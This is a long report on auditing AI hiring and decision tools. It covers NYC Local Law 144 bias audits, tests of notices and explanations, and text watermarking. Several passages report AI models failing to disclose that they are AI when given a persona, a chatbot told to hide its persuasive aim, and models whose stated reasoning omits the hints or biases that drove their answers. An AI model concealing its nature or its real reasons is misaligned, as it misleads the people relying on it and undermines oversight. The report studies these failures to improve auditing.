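The overall figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant.

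Galdón-Clavell found gaps by looking at particular groups and stages. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

At the matching stage, women's profiles went to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than men's. The gap appeared within 15 of 20 sectors and was significant in 12, so women being in lower-paid sectors does not alone explain it.

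Shortlisting produced further differences. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men. Women also did worse in mid-salary jobs, with a ratio of 0.79, but not in the lowest-paid ones. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

These figures show where the gaps appear, but not how much employers, TalentClue or the analysts each contributed to them. The data don't include candidates' skills or work experience, and 24% of entries lack the candidate's gender. The fall in women's share between matching and shortlisting could therefore reflect the analysts' judgment, differences in experience, or both. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap, because analysts choose which vacancies to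 match them with. Differences in experience could still explain some of it.

Testing TalentClue alone would have missed much of this. A paired test could have checked whether the platform ranked two similar profiles differently, but it would not have revealed that older people were absent or that analysts shortlisted fewer women in some sectors. TalentClue also lets users filter by sex and age. Even if it ranked a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old equally, an analyst could filter out the older candidate, and the agency would have no record of it.

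An ordinary outcome audit would also have found the full-time gap, without following the whole process, if it had separated full-time from part-time jobs. Following each stage is useful mainly for finding who was absent at the start and where women's share fell.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Both groups' chances of being shortlisted also fell over that period, from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if women's relative position had stayed the same. The gap shrank by more than that, so women's relative position probably improved, though the data don't show why.

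### What recruiters do with the tool's output

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) could separate a tool's recommendations from the recruiters' later choices. They studied 58,765 recruitment tasks at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it and search the database themselves. They couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender.

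Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the top candidates on the AI system's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they used the list and then searched for more people. But recruiters decided when to use the list, and may have used it for different kinds of jobs from those where they skipped it.

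A better comparison is limited to vacancies for which recruiters used the list. For these, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI system's top candidates, 0.79 for people the recruiters contacted from the list, and 0.88 for people they found by searching afterwards. The recruiters' choices therefore narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap may reflect the different occupations of men and women, because the ratio compares everyone in the database rather than only people qualified for each job.

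Recruiters don't always correct a tool's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI system chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without the system, they chose each group equally often. Jobindex's recruiters may have done better because they also searched for candidates themselves, but neither study tested that explanation. An employer that relies on human review should compare selection rates at the tool's cut-off with selection rates after recruiters decide.

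### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups get different results? | Outcome audit | Does not explain the gap |
| Does a name or other signal change the tool's output? | Paired test | Covers only the signals and settings tested |
| Where in the process does a gap appear? | Records from every stage | May not identify the cause |
| Do recruiters widen or narrow the gap? | Compare the tool's output with final decisions | Recruiters may use the tool for different jobs |
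| Who never enters the process? | Compare applicants with the local workforce | Does not explain why people are missing |

An employer with a small budget should usually start with its own records, because they cover real applicants and the real job. If the records show a gap, a paired test can show whether the screener reacts to names. If the screener doesn't, the employer should next check its job requirements, who applies, and what its recruiters do. An employer with too few applicants for a reliable outcome audit can still run a paired test, since it can create as many test résumés as it needs.

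## What New York City's mandatory bias audits showed

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a yearly bias audit of some employers' hiring tools. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits for commercial algorithms, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Researchers have since collected the published audits, and state auditors have examined the city's enforcement, making this the best-documented trial of compulsory fairness auditing.

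### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that screen people for jobs or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool has three main duties. It must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. The notice must identify the qualifications the tool assesses and state that candidates can request an alternative process. The employer does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

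The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no passing score, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. The fines, from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify.

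Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how the employer uses it. The tool has to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, an output meets this test only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law therefore covers a résumé screener that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off, but would not cover the same screener if recruiters treated its score as one of four equally important factors.

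### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

The sample was not typical of the city's employers. Most employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers added some they already knew had published audits, which could make publication look more common than it was. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

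About 95% of these employers had no visible report, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside a company can know whether it broke the law. They call this problem "null compliance". An employer with no visible report may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover the one it uses. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report on a page that nobody can find. It may also have received a bad result and kept it private. Only some of these are breaches, and a job seeker cannot tell which explanation applies.

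The researchers also asked the employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody publishes the selection rates of the human recruiters who took over.

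Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact has since reduced one legal risk of publishing, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

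### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits, and counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because much of this software falls outside the law and not every large company hires in New York City.

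About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants. The law lets auditors pool these data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. In several cases, different employers seemed to have posted identical results. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably shared the same underlying analyses. Pooling could explain this, but readers can then learn little from the results about how any one of these companies sets its cut-off.

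Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a function that picks random numbers. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups, however biased the tool is. Test data can be useful, as in a well-designed paired test, but only if the tool itself produces the scores.

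The law's measure for scoring tools has a different problem. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of everyone in the data, rather than how many advance. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the audit can miss a gap between the groups among those interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio among the people interviewed is 0.43.

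Auditors also disagreed about which group to use for comparison. The law uses the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. Leaving out a group can change the result considerably. If 17% of Black applicants, 20% of white applicants and 25% of a very small third group advance, the Black applicants' ratio is 0.68 when the auditor compares them with the small group, but 0.85 when the auditor leaves that group out and uses white applicants instead.

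Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule is meant to avoid unreliable figures from tiny groups, but a percentage is a poor way to do this. In a pooled audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, even though that is enough for a reliable selection rate. In an audit of 500 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of ten. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

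Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report similar difficulties from the auditors' side in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their firm, Eticas, built software to carry out these audits and ran into problems with the law's data requirements, demographic categories and metrics.

### What the ratios showed before and after counting missing data

The two studies seem to disagree about how often tools fell below the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits.

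Much of the difference comes from what they counted. A complete audit contains up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations of the two. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 2% chance of falling below 0.8, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will. Gerchick and colleagues also had more than three times as many reports, including a second year of audits. All the low ratios they found involved race or a combination of race and sex, not sex alone.

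Neither figure accounts for applicants whose race or sex the employer did not know. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several, it was missing for far more than half. For audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% if they had the same demographic mix as the other applicants.

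These percentages are worst cases and do not show that the tools were biased. But even by the second, more realistic figure, more than a quarter of the ratios could have been below the threshold.

Some companies nevertheless made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

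Following a tool over time was also difficult. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. The other employers may have ignored the yearly deadline, or they may have stopped using the tool and no longer needed an audit. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so only people who had saved the earlier results still had them.

### How the city checked compliance

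In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that 3 of the 12 test calls went to the right place and that the department received two complaints in two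 years.

Misdirected calls can explain only part of the low number of complaints. If three-quarters of real complaints were also misdirected, the two that arrived would mean that people made only about eight. A likelier reason is that applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, and those who do know cannot tell whether the law covers it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has ruled on these, but the difference is too large to attribute to a few borderline cases. The department had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics.

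All 32 companies had already published an audit, because they came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of the researchers behind the two studies worked. The review could therefore detect faults in those audits, but not employers that used a covered tool and published nothing.

Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. If the comptroller is right, the department could have asked large employers which tools they used and why they considered them exempt.

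In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The point about resources is reasonable, but the claim about non-compliance is weak. An employer with a missing report has not necessarily broken the law, but a lack of complaints does not prove that employers are obeying it. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with audit reviews, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

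### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws.

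These changes address the department's complaint about resources, and law firms now advise employers to make a list of their hiring tools before the city asks for one. The department has many other laws to enforce, however, so a larger budget is not evidence of penalties under Local Law 144. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

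### Scope, metric and enforcement

The weak results have three causes, and correcting one would leave the others in place.

| Cause | Effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employers can decide that a tool is exempt | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Metric | A published ratio can miss the gap at the employer's own cut-off | Report results at the cut-offs employers use, and for applicants whose group is unknown |
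| Enforcement | Nobody reliably finds missing or faulty audits | Require employers to file audits in a central public register |

The law's scope is probably the main reason there are so few reports, since 23 of the 26 employers that answered the survey said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit, but it would also require audits of tools whose results recruiters barely look at, which could be costly for small employers.

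Stricter enforcement of the present rules would produce more reports, but many would have the same defects, because the rules allow pooling data, using the median and omitting small groups. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report how applicants whose race or sex is unknown fared, and measure gaps across the whole range of scores. Auditors often already have the data to do both.

Both research teams recommend a central register. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before using a tool, keep earlier audits available and publish the results in a standard machine-readable format. This would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours of searching and stopped employers from quietly replacing old results. A register alone would not end null compliance, because an employer that considered its tool exempt would still file nothing. It would be more useful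 if those employers also had to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why they considered it exempt.

Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any number would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give the audits consequences, but small employers could fail it by chance, and every employer near the minimum would have a stronger reason to choose favourable data.

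Their other proposal is that employers also publish results for the human alternative. Otherwise, an applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for her group cannot tell whether she would do better or worse by asking for a person to read her résumé.

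## Testing notices and explanations given to people

An applicant in New York can ask for a person to read her résumé only if she knows that the employer uses an automated tool. Article 50 of the EU AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 also depend on people receiving information. This information can fail in four ways: it may never reach the applicant, it may be false, she may misunderstand it, or she may be unable to act on it. It makes sense to test for these in that order, because nobody can understand a notice that never arrived, and a clear but false explanation can do harm.

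| Test | Method | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is it present? | Test users go through the process, or software searches the site | All 60 test applicants see the notice before they submit |
| Is it true? | Compare it with system records, then change the factor it names and rerun the system | Every letter matches the log, and the score improves in at least 90 of 100 reruns |
| Do people understand it? | Comprehension study with a control group | At least 80% answer a question about the decision correctly, and clearly more than in the control group |
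| Can people act on it? | Track appeals, and submit test appeals that contain known errors | Reviewers correct at least 18 of 20 planted errors by the deadline |

These thresholds are illustrative. Colorado's law leaves the content and format of explanations to future rules. Morrison Foerster says the attorney general must adopt those rules before January 2027.

### Is the information present?

Test users should apply for jobs as real applicants do, because some notices reach only applicants. If a notice were missing 5% of the time, testers would see it on all of sixty visits only about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Sixty successful visits therefore suggest that the notice is missing less often than that, but do not prove that it always appears. The visits should cover different jobs, devices and languages, since a fault may affect only one job, device or language.

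Automated searches cover more pages but can accept uninformative wording. *Application API*, technical documentation from the hiring-software vendor SmartRecruiters, offers employers the label "Your application data may be processed by AI." A search would count this as a notice, but an applicant can't tell from "may" whether a tool scored her. The auditor should list the facts a notice must contain and check for each one.

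To check whether a chatbot discloses that it is AI, the test user has a conversation with it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) put the same questions to models with and without an assigned profession. Without one, the models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses. When their instructions gave them a role such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, the figure fell to 36.2%. An auditor who tested only the underlying model would therefore have passed products that often fail to disclose that they are AI.

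Software can grade an AI system's replies. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for an automated grader. Some of its tests instruct the AI system never to admit to being AI.

### How lenders and vendors generate explanations

To check whether an explanation is true, a tester needs to know how the company produced it. One common method, feature attribution, scores each input by how much it contributed to the result. Another, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result.

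*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a credit example that shows how the two can differ. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, so an applicant with all four scores 9.5. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6.

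Many lenders use Shapley values to divide the total among the factors. The calculation starts from a reference applicant, here with a score of 0, and replaces that person's details with the real applicant's one at a time, in every possible order:

share of a factor = average over all orders of (score after adding it − score before adding it)

The short history adds nothing when it comes before the heavy credit use and 4 when it comes after. Each happens in half the orders, so its share is the average, 2.

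| Factor | Shapley share | Score if only this factor improves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
| Late payment | 3 | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | Refuse |

US lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender that names the two factors with the largest Shapley shares will tell her about the late payment and the inquiries. Both counted against her, but fixing either one alone would not have got her the loan, while fixing either of the factors the lender left out would have. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

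The shares also depend on which reference applicant the lender chooses. Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval line, because the notice should show where the rejected applicant fell short. If the lender chooses one well above the line, it may give the rejected applicant's income as a reason for denial even though that income would have been high enough for approval.

A counterfactual explanation might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had used less of her credit. This is easier to act on, but several such explanations can be true at once, and the lender chooses which to give. The explanation may also stop being true over time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who follows the advice and assumes it still holds when she is two years older. With a complex model, the change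 in her age alone could alter the result.

### Is the explanation true?

The auditor can start by comparing letters with the system's records to catch copying errors and letters based on the wrong kind of record. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that a model may give income half the weight on average, while credit history decides a particular case. A letter based on the averages would give that applicant the wrong reason.

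Since a logged reason may not have affected the decision, the auditor also needs to test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model behaved for that input. Two common measures do this by removing information:

- Comprehensiveness = full score − score without the named factors. A higher value is better, because it means that the named factors mattered.
- Sufficiency = full score − score with only the named factors. A lower value is better, because it means that the named factors account for most of the result.

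Applied to the credit example, these measures disagree about which pair of reasons is more faithful.

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment and inquiries | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 |
| Short history and late payment | 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 |

The pair with the late payment and inquiries scores better on sufficiency, and the pair with the short history scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders like this, and argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of measure. Comprehensiveness seems more useful for a refused applicant who wants something to correct, because it measures what would happen if the named problems disappeared.

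The same approach works for the résumé screener. Suppose a rejection letter cites a lack of project management experience. The auditor adds that experience to a copy of the résumé, scores both versions several times, and checks whether the average score rises by more than the usual variation between runs. The auditor also scores a control copy with an unrelated addition of similar length, to check whether added length alone raises the score.

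The auditor should record the score as well as the decision, because an applicant who lacks two essential qualifications may still be rejected after gaining one, even though the letter gave a true reason. The test can also give a misleading result if the edit changes more than the named factor, for example by making the applicant look more senior.

### What language models leave out

An auditor who changes only the stated reason cannot find an influence that the explanation left out. To find one, the auditor has to change other details and look for cases where the decision changes but the explanation does not mention the changed detail. Roy and colleagues checked whether their screeners' assessments agreed with the résumés, but they caution that agreement does not establish what caused the model's output.

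Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences on models' decisions that their explanations leave out. One language model read a few applications and suggested details that might affect the decision, and software then ran paired tests of each detail on many applications. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported a detail if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. The reported effects ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

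In the loan task, adding one sentence about religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

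Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to follow 40 hidden biases, and the method found 34 of them. It can miss influences that nobody thinks to suggest, and an edit meant to change one detail may change others. Some unmentioned factors may also be legitimate reasons for a decision.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

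The answer a user sees can reveal even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the same models followed a misleading hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of 819 answers. Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase or count a word such as "source" when it is unrelated to the hint. Exam questions also differ from decisions about people, so these percentages are not estimates for a hiring tool.

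*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because an incomplete account is not necessarily false. This is a fair criticism of studies that treat every omission as unfaithful. A refused applicant, though, receives one letter, and if it omits the deciding factor, she may spend months fixing something else.

### Do people understand it?

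In a comprehension study, people like those who will receive the notice read it and answer questions that have correct answers. For the credit example, a good question is whether clearing the late payment alone would have led to approval. Asking people how well they understood the notice is less reliable, because a fluent explanation can make readers think they understood it when they didn't.

The wording of an explanation can affect how well it works. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value with ones that gave a range (for example, that any income between £32,000 and £40,000 would have been enough). Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model relative to a control group.

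A control group matters because people may already know what the notice tells them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and a description of the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

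| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference to how much the chatbot persuaded people, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. An auditor who tested only recall would have rated the label excellent. But at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them little new information. They did not already know the chatbot's aim, and learning it roughly halved the persuasion. The experiment used topics on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and this reduction could fade as people get used to such notices.

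More trust is not a sign of better understanding either. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had good reason not to defer to the AI system, because they had an important fact about personality fit and knew that the system lacked it. Seeing the system's reasoning still made them agree with it more often. They agreed 81.3% of the time when they saw a brief version of the reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they saw none.

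Less trust can be harmless, or even useful. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with different notices about the use of AI. Only the detailed notices lowered trust, but both detailed and one-line notices led readers to check sources more often. A company that judged its notices by customer trust alone would probably choose the one-line notice, even though the detailed one prompted more checking.

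### Can people act on it?

An explanation can be true and clear but still give useless advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the US. Their assets are above the limit and they own a suitable home, either of which is enough to exclude them. A language model's explanation included only the assets. If they reduced their assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify them.

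Arunkumar tested 20 models on benefit rules and software access rules, using a program that calculated whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the refusal. In cases with several reasons for refusal, 17,859 explanations gave at least one complete and correct reason, but 37% of them would have left the person refused even if the facts they gave were changed. The strongest commercial models avoided this in 92% to 99% of such cases, but did worse when four or more independent reasons applied. Asking a model to list every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had much room to improve.

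Some refused applicants can do nothing to change a model's prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), a study of credit models, reports that this was true of 22.2% of the refused applicants in its results. A lender should tell such applicants so, rather than give them a list of things to improve.

Other applicants need to challenge the facts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a wrong decision sometimes originates outside the model. If a credit bureau has confused two people with the same name, "late payment" may accurately explain the model's decision even though the applicant did not pay late. She needs to see the record, have somewhere to send a correction, and reach somebody who can change the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* requires human intervention to include a review that could change the decision.

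An employer can track how many people appeal, how long they wait and how many decisions change, but these figures are easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 applicants are rejected, ten appeal and six succeed. The employer cannot tell from the 60% success rate whether the other 990 had weak cases or did not know they could appeal. It could review a random sample of those 990. If 5% of the sample had been wrongly rejected, about 50 of the 990 probably had a good case that they never made.

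An auditor can use test appeals to check the reviewers. The auditor submits applications in which the tool has misread a date or missed a qualification, appeals each rejection, and counts how many errors the reviewers correct. The test should also include some appeals without merit, because otherwise a reviewer who accepted every appeal would get a perfect score.

### Do notices protect anyone?

Critics can argue that notices give people more to read without protecting them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result supports this for labels that repeat what users already know. In hiring, a notice can also put people off. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI had matched them with employers. In *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, a field experiment with 2,000 people in public-sector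 recruitment, disclosing the use of AI made candidates less interested in an offer.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026) found in an online experiment that people were less likely to apply when a language model took part in the evaluation, and that the effect was stronger for women. This was true even when a human also took part, so promising human review may not persuade these people to apply.

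The reply is that people are reacting to the use of AI, and hiding it would stop them deciding for themselves. Applicants also appear to want more than a label. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US jobseekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features.

| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance that jobseekers chose it |
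|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| Human involvement in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

People did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, which suggests that they want one partly for its own sake. But they were choosing between imaginary systems, and people who say they value an appeal may never file one.

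The critics have a strong case against labels that give people no new information, but a much weaker one against giving people a specific reason or a working way to appeal, because a rejected applicant usually has no other way to discover a mistake in her record. Employers could reduce the burden by putting the reason and the way to appeal at the top of the rejection letter and the technical details on a separate page.

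## Testing content marks and public documentation

Besides explaining individual decisions to applicants, providers and public bodies owe information to people and organisations they never deal with directly, such as someone who sees an AI-generated photograph, the platform that hosts it, or a regulator. They supply it mainly through machine-readable marks in the content and published documents about their systems.

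### Metadata, watermarks and lookups

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, stating that an AI system made or altered the content. The provider signs the note with a secret cryptographic key so that other people's software can check whether anyone has changed it. Meta, OpenAI and Google have announced plans to use C2PA, an open standard for such notes. Although the note is easy to read, a screenshot does not preserve it, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that social media platforms routinely strip metadata when people upload files.

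A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes watermarks as subtle patterns in an image's pixels, a recording's sound waves, or a text's choice of words.

A provider can also keep records of its outputs and search them when somebody submits a file. A log stores the output itself, which suits text. A fingerprint is a condensed description of an image or recording that stays similar when the image or recording is slightly changed. Nobody can remove the record by editing the file, but the provider has to store information about what its customers made.

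### How one text watermark works

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August watermarks all the text it generates. The method is based on SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how it works and tests the open-source version.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from the likely tokens. With the watermark, it draws several candidates at each step. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a number for each candidate, called its g-value, and the candidate with the higher g-value wins. The real system runs several rounds of this tournament. In a simplified version with one round, two candidates, and g-values of 0 or 1, if the model draws "cold" and "mild" and the key gives them 0 and 1, it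 writes "mild". With another key it might have written "cold", and a reader would notice nothing odd about either word.

A detector with the same key recalculates the g-value of every token and takes the average. In unmarked text, about half the g-values are 1. In marked text, when the candidates differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 unless both candidates had 0, so this happens three-quarters of the time. When both candidates are the same token, the key has no effect. Therefore:

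expected average = 0.5 + 0.25 × share of steps where the candidates differ

Suppose the candidates differ at 60% of the steps in a 200-token passage. The expected average for a marked passage is then 0.65. Unmarked passages of this length average about 0.5, and only about 1% exceed 0.582. A detector that flags everything above 0.582 would catch about 98% of the marked passages.

Computer code gives the model fewer choices. If the candidates differ at only 10% of steps, the expected average is 0.525, and the same detector would catch about 5% of marked passages. Nemecek and colleagues found that detection on code was close to chance in practice.

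Editing also weakens the signal. Because each g-value depends on the preceding tokens, replacing one word also disturbs the next few values. If edits disturb half of the g-values in the first passage, its expected average falls to 0.575 and the detection rate to about 42%. In published research, this type of watermark largely survives light editing, but a thorough paraphrase removes it.

Many users complained that Claude's watermark would damage its output, especially code. Nemecek and colleagues found that the watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed did, the seed being the number that starts the model's random draws. It lowered the correctness of one model's code by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other model's code. They tested openly available models, so the results do not establish how Anthropic's own settings affect Claude.

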